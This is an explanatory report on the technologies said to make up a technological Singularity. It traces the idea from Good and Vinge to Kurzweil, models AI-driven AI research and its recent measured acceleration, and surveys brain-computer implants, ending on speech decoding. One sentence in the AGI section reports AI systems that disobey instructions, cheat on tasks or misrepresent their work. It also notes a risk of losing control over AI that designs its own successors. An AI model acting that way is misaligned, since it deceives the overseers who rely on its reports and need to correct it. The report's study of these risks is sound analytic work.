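# The Six Technologies of a Technological Singularity: AGI, Human-Machine Interfaces, Genetic Engineering, Nanotechnology, Cheap Energy and Space Exploration

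## What a technological Singularity is and which technologies it is built from

A technological Singularity is a supposed period of technological change so fast that nobody can use the past to predict the human future beyond it. The idea took shape among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, spread through science fiction in the 1980s and reached a wide public through the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's books. In popular accounts, it usually combines six technologies: artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work; human-machine interfaces, which connect brains to computers; genetic engineering; nanotechnology, which in its most ambitious form means building objects atom by atom; cheap energy; and space exploration.

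### From the ultraintelligent machine to the Singularity

The word "singularity" was first applied to technology in a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam recalled discussing the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Decades later, *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), gave the word its present use. Vinge remarks that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not of minds better than human ones.

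I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought those minds into the discussion. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) set out the steps. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, he expected science to develop far faster than ever before.

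Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In the central passage, which Vinge quotes at length, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems.

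"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be or how long the work will take. Good's premises allow for runaway growth, steady exponential growth or a slowdown. If the first machine needs two years to design its successor and each successor needs half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years. In theory, an endless series of generations would fit into those four years, though physical limits would stop it well before then. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last, and the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, every round takes two years. Growth is then exponential, provided each round improves the machine by the same factor. If difficulty rises faster still, the process slows down.

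In 1962 Good conceded that machines might turn out to be no more than very useful tools for looking things up, translating and composing uninspired music. In that case, the best hope of an intelligence explosion lay with "specially bred men and women". He thought such a limit on machines was unlikely, and added that the bred geniuses might be the ones to overcome it. Human biology was therefore part of the idea almost from the start, as a fallback.

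Vinge made it a route in its own right. He presented his essay at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993, and in it he replaced Good's machine with greater-than-human intelligence of any kind. Vinge names four ways of getting there:

- Computers may "awake" and become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, may do the same.
- Interfaces may become so intimate that a person with a computer counts as superhumanly intelligent.
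- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He supposed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He also thought a direct link to the brain would greatly help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. A connection into the optic nerve might carry around a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

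Vinge uses an analogy to explain why a smarter mind would change so much. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, while humans try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals. A smarter mind could also differ in quality, so Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He illustrates the difference by asking whether a thousand years of thinking by a dog would ever add up to one human insight.

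Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, bases the Singularity on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. As one levels off, another takes over, and because people use the products of each stage to build the next, the overall pace of progress keeps rising exponentially. In computing, his main example, he counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in this sequence and expects three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth.

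Kurzweil put numbers on this in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article in The Futurist. He wrote that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, so the whole twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will bring about 20,000. If each decade is credited with the rate reached at its end, the twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or just under 20 years, and the twenty-first comes to 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the second figure drops to about 14,800. The arithmetic is fine, but it depends on the doubling, and nobody can measure "years of progress" directly. A new S-curve also has to begin each time an old one flattens, and the past successes of computing don't guarantee that it will.

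Even endless growth in hardware might not produce a Singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) imagined a law under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in usefulness. He offered this, along with catastrophe, as a way the Singularity might not happen, and called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing".

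Kurzweil expects the trend to continue through three overlapping revolutions. In genetics, people learn the information processes of life and reprogram them to fight disease and ageing. In nanotechnology, they rebuild bodies, brains and the physical world molecule by molecule. The third is robotics, by which he mainly means AI, with or without a mechanical body. He considers it the most profound of the three because the capacity of machines keeps growing, while bioengineering would hardly change that of humans. In The Futurist, he puts human capacity at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He expects people to merge with machines and would count the resulting intelligence as human, whereas Good expected machines to leave people behind.

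### Three meanings of one word

These writers are not describing quite the same thing, and "Singularity" now carries three meanings.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's main sense and probably von Neumann's: technology advances faster and faster until life is transformed.

Vinge's metaphor comes from the sense of a singularity as *a limit to prediction*. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing there has to be infinite. Vinge drew his comparison from physics, using the term for a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He noticed the effect among science-fiction writers, who had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years ahead but now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer the present.

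*An intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round makes the next one faster.

The three ideas are distinct and can even conflict, though people often treat them as one. Kurzweil predicts dates by extending smooth curves, which works only if the future stays fairly predictable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that this conflicts with a strict limit to prediction. An intelligence explosion could happen even after a long period of slow progress. A limit that ruled out all knowledge of life after the Singularity would be too strong, because it would leave nobody with grounds for preferring one way of reaching it to another. Vinge himself did not apply the limit strictly, since he went on to discuss extinction, immortality and the treatment of unaltered humans.

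Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, fusion power and cities on Mars would not make a Singularity, however much they changed daily life. Other writers use the word more loosely, for any radical transformation caused by new technology.

The difference matters more now that prominent people say the Singularity has started. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said so in July 2026, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Such claims are hard to check, partly because people might never agree on when a soft takeoff, which would last years, began or ended. Vinge made this point in 2005 and contrasted it with what he called a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours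 and which nobody could miss.

### How the list came to have six items

The lists of technologies developed separately, and each author chose items to suit a purpose. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in 1998 and was alarmed by part of an unpublished book that Kurzweil gave him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned against robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (GNR), the same three technologies that Kurzweil later made into his revolutions. Joy chose them because he thought they were more dangerous in one respect than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Those weapons had required rare materials or large-scale activities, whereas GNR technologies could copy themselves and would need little beyond knowledge. Power stations and rockets don't meet these criteria, which may explain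 why he left them out.

In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. The four converging fields were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Cognitive science replaced robotics as a separate field, as one would expect in a report about making people more capable.

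Joel Garreau, a reporter and editor at The Washington Post, named another four technologies in his 2005 book *Radical Evolution*: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, which he shortens to GRIN. *The Future of Humankind*, Scientific American's review of the book, mentions that such technologies might enable superintelligent machines, bodies that do not age, and direct connections between brains or between a brain and a computer. Garreau relies on the sense of the Singularity as accelerating change. According to Thompson, in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, Garreau describes a "Curve" of accelerating evolution that could end in a Singularity. He sketches three outcomes, Heaven, Hell and Prevail, and favours Prevail.

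| | Vinge, 1993 | Joy, 2000 | US report, 2002 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Garreau, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | computers that "awake" | robotics | information technology, in part | robotics | robotics and information technology |
| Interfaces | a route of their own | no separate item | cognitive science, in part | no separate item | no separate item |
| Genetic engineering | biology | yes | biotechnology | genetics | genetics |
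| Nanotechnology | not a route | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cheap energy | no | no | no | a topic within nanotechnology | no |
| Space exploration | no | no | no | a topic within the long-run impact | no |

The two bottom rows are nearly empty because energy and space come from older hopes. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed rotating space colonies for thousands of people. Workers would build them from lunar material, and the colonies would pay their way by making satellites that beam solar power to Earth. Both hopes were about escaping material limits, and neither depended on superhuman intelligence. Later writers about the Singularity adopted them as things that a much more capable civilisation would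 want and could get. The list of six is therefore a convention with no single author.

The six technologies divide fairly well into two groups. AGI, human-machine interfaces and genetic engineering could raise intelligence itself, and they match three of Vinge's four routes to a Singularity. His remaining route, in which a computer network and its users together become superhumanly intelligent, no longer appears on most lists. Nanotechnology, cheap energy and space exploration extend power over matter. By Vinge's definition, only the intelligence group could start a Singularity, while the matter group would affect how far it went. The division is not exact. Kurzweil wants to use nanotechnology inside the brain to add fast connections between neurons, and much of genetic engineering aims to cure disease rather than raise intelligence.

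### Four stages of a milestone

Writers on the Singularity often describe products on sale, laboratory results and pure hopes in the same paragraph and with the same confidence. This report uses four grades to distinguish them.

A milestone is *in use* if it works outside the laboratory, as solar panels do. It is *demonstrated* if someone has shown it in an experiment. The Futurist describes an implant by the company MicroCHIPS that released drugs from hundreds of tiny wells. In 2006 the implant still had to go through trials, so it was demonstrated but not in use. A milestone is *designed* if someone has worked it out on paper and no known physical obstacle prevents it, as with O'Neill's colonies. It is *conjectured* if someone has proposed it without a worked design, as Vinge did with the network that wakes up.

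The grades apply to single milestones, because one technology can have milestones at all four stages at once. They also don't indicate when a milestone will be reached. O'Neill's space colonies, for example, have been at the design stage for about fifty years.

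## Artificial general intelligence: AI that carries out AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so the loop that Good described in 1965 has begun, though people still take part in it. Typically, someone has an idea for training a model better or more cheaply, writes the code, tries it on a small model and, if the results look good, tries it on a bigger one. Companies handed the coding over to AI first. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, collected the companies' own figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI systems there completed with only high-level supervision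 rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

AI that helps with AI research is therefore in use. AGI would do all of that research and every other kind of intellectual work. Nobody has a detailed design known to lead to AGI, so it remains conjectural, however close it may be. How quickly today's AI could become AGI depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

### The feedback model

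Economists describe the loop with two quantities. A is software efficiency: if A doubles, a developer can get the same capability from half the computing power. R is research effort. The model is then

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort makes A grow twice as fast. The real value is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises to compensate. The equation goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) both use it.

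As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it instead, on a fixed stock of chips, then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

If λ − β = 0.2 and the first doubling of A takes six months, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The series 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … months adds up to about 46 months, or 3.9 years. A would be infinite by then under the formula, so some physical limit would have to make the formula fail sooner.

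With λ − β = −0.2, each doubling of A takes 1.15 times as long as the last. A keeps growing, roughly as the fifth power of time, but there is no intelligence explosion.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |
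| All doublings | 3.9 years | no end | no end |

### What the exponents might be

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio can be worked out from past growth. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, R^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and a value above 1 means the loop speeds up.

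*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, and that research inputs grow by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for an intelligence explosion. The 0.92 figure combines four estimates. The most relevant one measures how much less computation models need each year to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That estimate is 1.17, and using it alone would raise the ratio to 1.36.

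Other estimates are also above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, relies on a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues that found about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. A study by Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 1.5 years.

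A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee anything so dramatic, because the speed depends on the difference between the exponents. GATE's default values are λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which give a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of 0.08. If the first doubling took six months, the whole series would last 9.3 years. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the ratio is the same but the difference is 0.2, and the series would take 3.9 years. The data are also thin, and the evidence on returns to software research is inconclusive, according to Google DeepMind's paper.

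### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Those ratios come from years when people did nearly all the research. The most direct evidence on what happens when AI contributes is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

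METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of running the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

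METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with a total speedup of 1.9 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. It let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

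Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump, with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise the same pace as before. The distinction matters because one good idea can produce a jump, whereas a feedback loop should change the pace. He thinks adding recent models that Anthropic has kept for internal use makes the single-jump reading much harder to defend, and it raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's own evaluators, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement isn't getting easier.

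If the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability comes from training compute multiplied by software improvements, and AI speeds up only the software. If each used to contribute half of the growth, software progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Finding software improvements takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly 10. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, though people are not very good at judging how much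 a tool helps them.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but she thinks the company had already crossed it. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already passed an early warning threshold.

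### Choosing the next experiment

AI took over writing code before other parts of research. The next part is deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, a skill researchers call taste. If AI were bad at this, people would still limit the pace of research, however fast AI wrote the code.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it separately, using eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes experiments in words and interprets the reports, while a second AI, the same one in every run, writes all the code. Each attempt may use one high-end graphics chip for 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. A model that reaches that score with half the chip time has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

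The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4 from 2023. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time and the agent that wrote the code, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123.

A separate score ignores chip time and measures only the quality of the finished solution. It has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach good answers much sooner, but the quality of those answers has kept improving at the old pace.

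The models also didn't come up with anything new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI with web access sort 540 of the models' official submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none had a structural component missing from the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs included no inventions either. The human experts' submissions also had none, so the test doesn't show that people would have done better. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything.

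The tasks are also tidier than real research, since every proposal gets a quick and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

### What current systems do well and badly

Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take a person seconds. Working on their own, AI systems found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately than people which research ideas will succeed.

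One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are easier to get into than the conferences that host them, so this was an early proof of concept and did not show that AI could already replace a research group.

AI systems still do other parts of human work badly. Chan and colleagues list systems that disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, though the researchers may need days. In *TasteVal*, the best human experts measured how much a result varied from one run to the next and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation.

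AI is also weak at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which of each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. The test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong, but a laboratory has to choose its projects before it knows how they will turn out. AI seems to do best where a checker or a score quickly shows whether it has succeeded, and AI research includes a lot of such work.

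### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that growth rarely accelerates for long, so predicting that it will requires strong evidence, and that defenders of the claim had offered little. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physics limits how far hardware can improve.

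His example of ideas getting harder to find is computer chips. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The finding is sound, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the model already accounts for harder ideas through β. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about every two years, or some 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The ratio of returns was therefore about 5, well above the threshold of 1, so progress outpaced the extra effort even though ideas got much harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the related point that progress can speed up even as further improvements take more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. Estimates of the ratio for AI software, however, are much closer to 1.

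Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, in chess for example. This is close to the logarithmic law that Vinge imagined in 2005. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. On the Elo scale for chess, every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. The feedback loop depends on how much each gain on the scale helps research. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI. If that continued, linear growth on the index would mean exponential growth in the efficiency of experiments.

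Thorstad's demand for evidence was fair when he made it, and there is more evidence now. Physical limits would still stop such a process eventually, but they don't prevent it from starting.

### Chips, training runs and other slow steps

A shortage of computing power may be a more serious obstacle than ideas becoming harder to find. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips. Suppose R depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's rough model. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the labour but raises R by only 41%. The loop then speeds up only if λ/β is above 2, and none of the central estimates for AI software reaches that. Estimates of λ/β based only on staff numbers are probably also too high, because the companies were adding chips at the same time.

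One reply is that if small experiments remain informative, better software also reduces the compute they need, so the same chips can run more of them and the threshold falls back towards 1. This reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and Chan and colleagues say the limited data would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. Nobody outside the companies knows which is the case.

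Better research taste also gets more research out of a fixed number of chips, because a model that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that noise makes unavoidable. Making Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments raised its measured efficiency 1.38-fold, but the 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain.

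Training time is a separate constraint, since large runs can take three months or more. In the worked example with λ − β = 0.2, the sixth doubling takes three months, so every later one would have to happen faster than a company can train a large model. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run or make training more efficient, but it is unclear how much this would help. Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed of research. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

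Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, this requires each extra point on the ECI to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the increase since the launch of coding agents at about 9% per point, and rising. They made this estimate in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and did not account for taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added taste and found that a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the laboratory would pass only in the upper half of that range, and it would not pass at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

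METR's doubling shows that AI now multiplies the work of researchers, which is the first half of the loop. Whether λ exceeds β once people and new chips stop contributing is still unknown. The doubling doesn't settle this, because Anthropic was not working with a fixed stock of chips, and the published estimates are too close to the threshold to give either side much support. The intelligence explosion is still a conjecture, but the evidence for it is better than it was a year ago.

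### What AGI would change

The supply of skilled work would change first. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, and can do only one job at a time. Once a model can do the job, its owner can run as many copies as the chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. They add that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

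Some things would remain scarce. An AI could design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to patients one by one. Skilled workers who do their whole job on a screen would face competition from AI first, and they could lose income and bargaining power.

AI that carries out AI research could also concentrate power. Governments, armies and companies depend on large numbers of people who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, a leader would need the consent of far fewer people. Chan and colleagues also worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first. The owners of the chips would have more influence than they do now. Concentration is not certain, however, because capabilities may spread quickly from one developer to others, and some capabilities may favour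 defence over attack.

The last change is harder to compare with anything in history. People have always been the most capable minds they knew of. They would probably lose that position one field at a time, perhaps in mathematics and cybersecurity first. They would then have to judge work they could not have done themselves, including AI systems' work on their own successors, where mistakes could lead to a loss of control. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but no such checker exists for a medical treatment, an economic policy or the design of the next AI model.

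## Human-machine interfaces: implants that read and stimulate the brain

One proposed way to keep up with such machines is to connect human brains to them. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 largely for that reason, and the company makes the best-known brain-computer interface. These devices record brain activity and turn it into commands, or stimulate the brain to send signals in. So far, almost everyone with such an implant is ill or injured and wants to speak, move or see again. Their results are the best evidence of what an implant could do for a healthy person who wants to keep pace with AI.

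### From a neuron to a spoken word

The best-documented user of a speech implant is a man researchers call T15. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. By age 45 he could still move his eyes and, a little, his neck, but only practised listeners could understand his speech. In the summer of 2023 surgeons placed four silicon chips in the part of his brain that controls speech. Each chip has 64 needle-shaped electrodes 1.5 mm long. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe what happens when he tries to speak.

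Neurons that would normally move his lips and tongue still fire, although the muscles barely respond. Each firing briefly changes the voltage around the cell, and a nearby electrode picks up the change. The system measures the voltage at all 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Software removes background noise and, every 20 milliseconds, calculates two numbers for each electrode (512 in total): how often the voltage crosses a threshold that marks a firing neuron, and how much power the signal has at the frequencies typical of firing.

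The next step is the decoder, a neural network of the same general type as those behind chatbots. Every 80 milliseconds it estimates the probability that T15 is trying to make each of the 39 sounds of American English, or no sound. It learned to match brain activity to sounds using sentences that T15 had either read from a screen or confirmed the system had decoded correctly, so the researchers knew the wording. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak, and at the end of the sentence a synthetic voice, trained to sound like his own before the illness, can read them aloud.

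The system turns 7.7 million voltage readings a second into about one word a second. The recorded signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining the decoder in the background on his latest sentences.

The same electrodes let him control a computer mouse. When he imagines moving his right hand, a second decoder converts the brain activity into the cursor's speed and direction.

### Better signals need riskier surgery

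Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. In its 2026 post *Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, Aleph, a company developing an alternative, attributes the blurring to the way electric fields spread through the head and says extra sensors can't fix it.

Surgeons can get a clearer signal by opening the skull and laying a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface, or on the tough membrane that covers it. Each electrode measures the combined activity of many neurons. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* gives two advantages over needle electrodes: surface electrodes may disturb less tissue, and losing individual neurons from the recording should matter less. According to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a review of the field, one person with late-stage ALS used an implant at home for about seven years without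 a major technical failure. But that kind of system decodes something close to a mouse click, which is a much slower way to communicate than decoded speech.

Synchron, a New York company, avoids open brain surgery by threading a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. In a US trial with six participants, the device caused no deaths or permanent disability in the first year. With only 16 electrodes recording through the wall of a vein, it picks up enough signal for users to choose items on a screen, but far too little to decode free speech.

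Electrodes that penetrate the brain can record individual neurons, but they carry a risk of bleeding, infection and scarring, and they can move. In Neuralink's first recipient, many of the flexible threads slipped out of place, and only 15% to 20% of the electrodes kept working. Musk said roughly 400 of 1,024 electrodes, or 39%, were working in the second recipient, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. T15's older, stiffer needles have done better, with more than 90% of the electrodes on each of his chips still detecting firing neurons after 19 months. However, they require a pair of metal sockets on his skull, with wires passing through the skin.

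The number of electrodes matters as well as their position. One of the fastest speech implants so far used electrodes on the surface of the brain, and it had many more of them than Synchron's device. Aleph estimates that even a thousand electrodes cover at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to control a cursor but not to read thoughts that involve many regions at once.

Several companies hope to escape the trade-off. Aleph sends ultrasound through the skull to track blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. In June 2026 it published a very detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain. The image does not yet show that the method can read thoughts, and blood flow lags neural activity by a second or more. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026 for interfaces that would use molecules and ultrasound instead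 of electrodes. Kurzweil, who has long proposed sending nanorobots into the brain, now advises a start-up whose nanoparticles would enter the brain through the nose, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

### How well people can speak through an implant

In 2023, two teams reported in the same issue of Nature on implants that decode attempted speech from brain activity. At Stanford, a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute through needle electrodes in her brain, with 23.8% of the words wrong. At the University of California, San Francisco, a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke reached 78 words a minute through electrodes on the surface of her brain, and a digital face on a screen spoke for her. About a quarter of her words were wrong, and the system's vocabulary was only about 1,000 words. At these error rates, a listener can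 follow a conversation, but only with effort.

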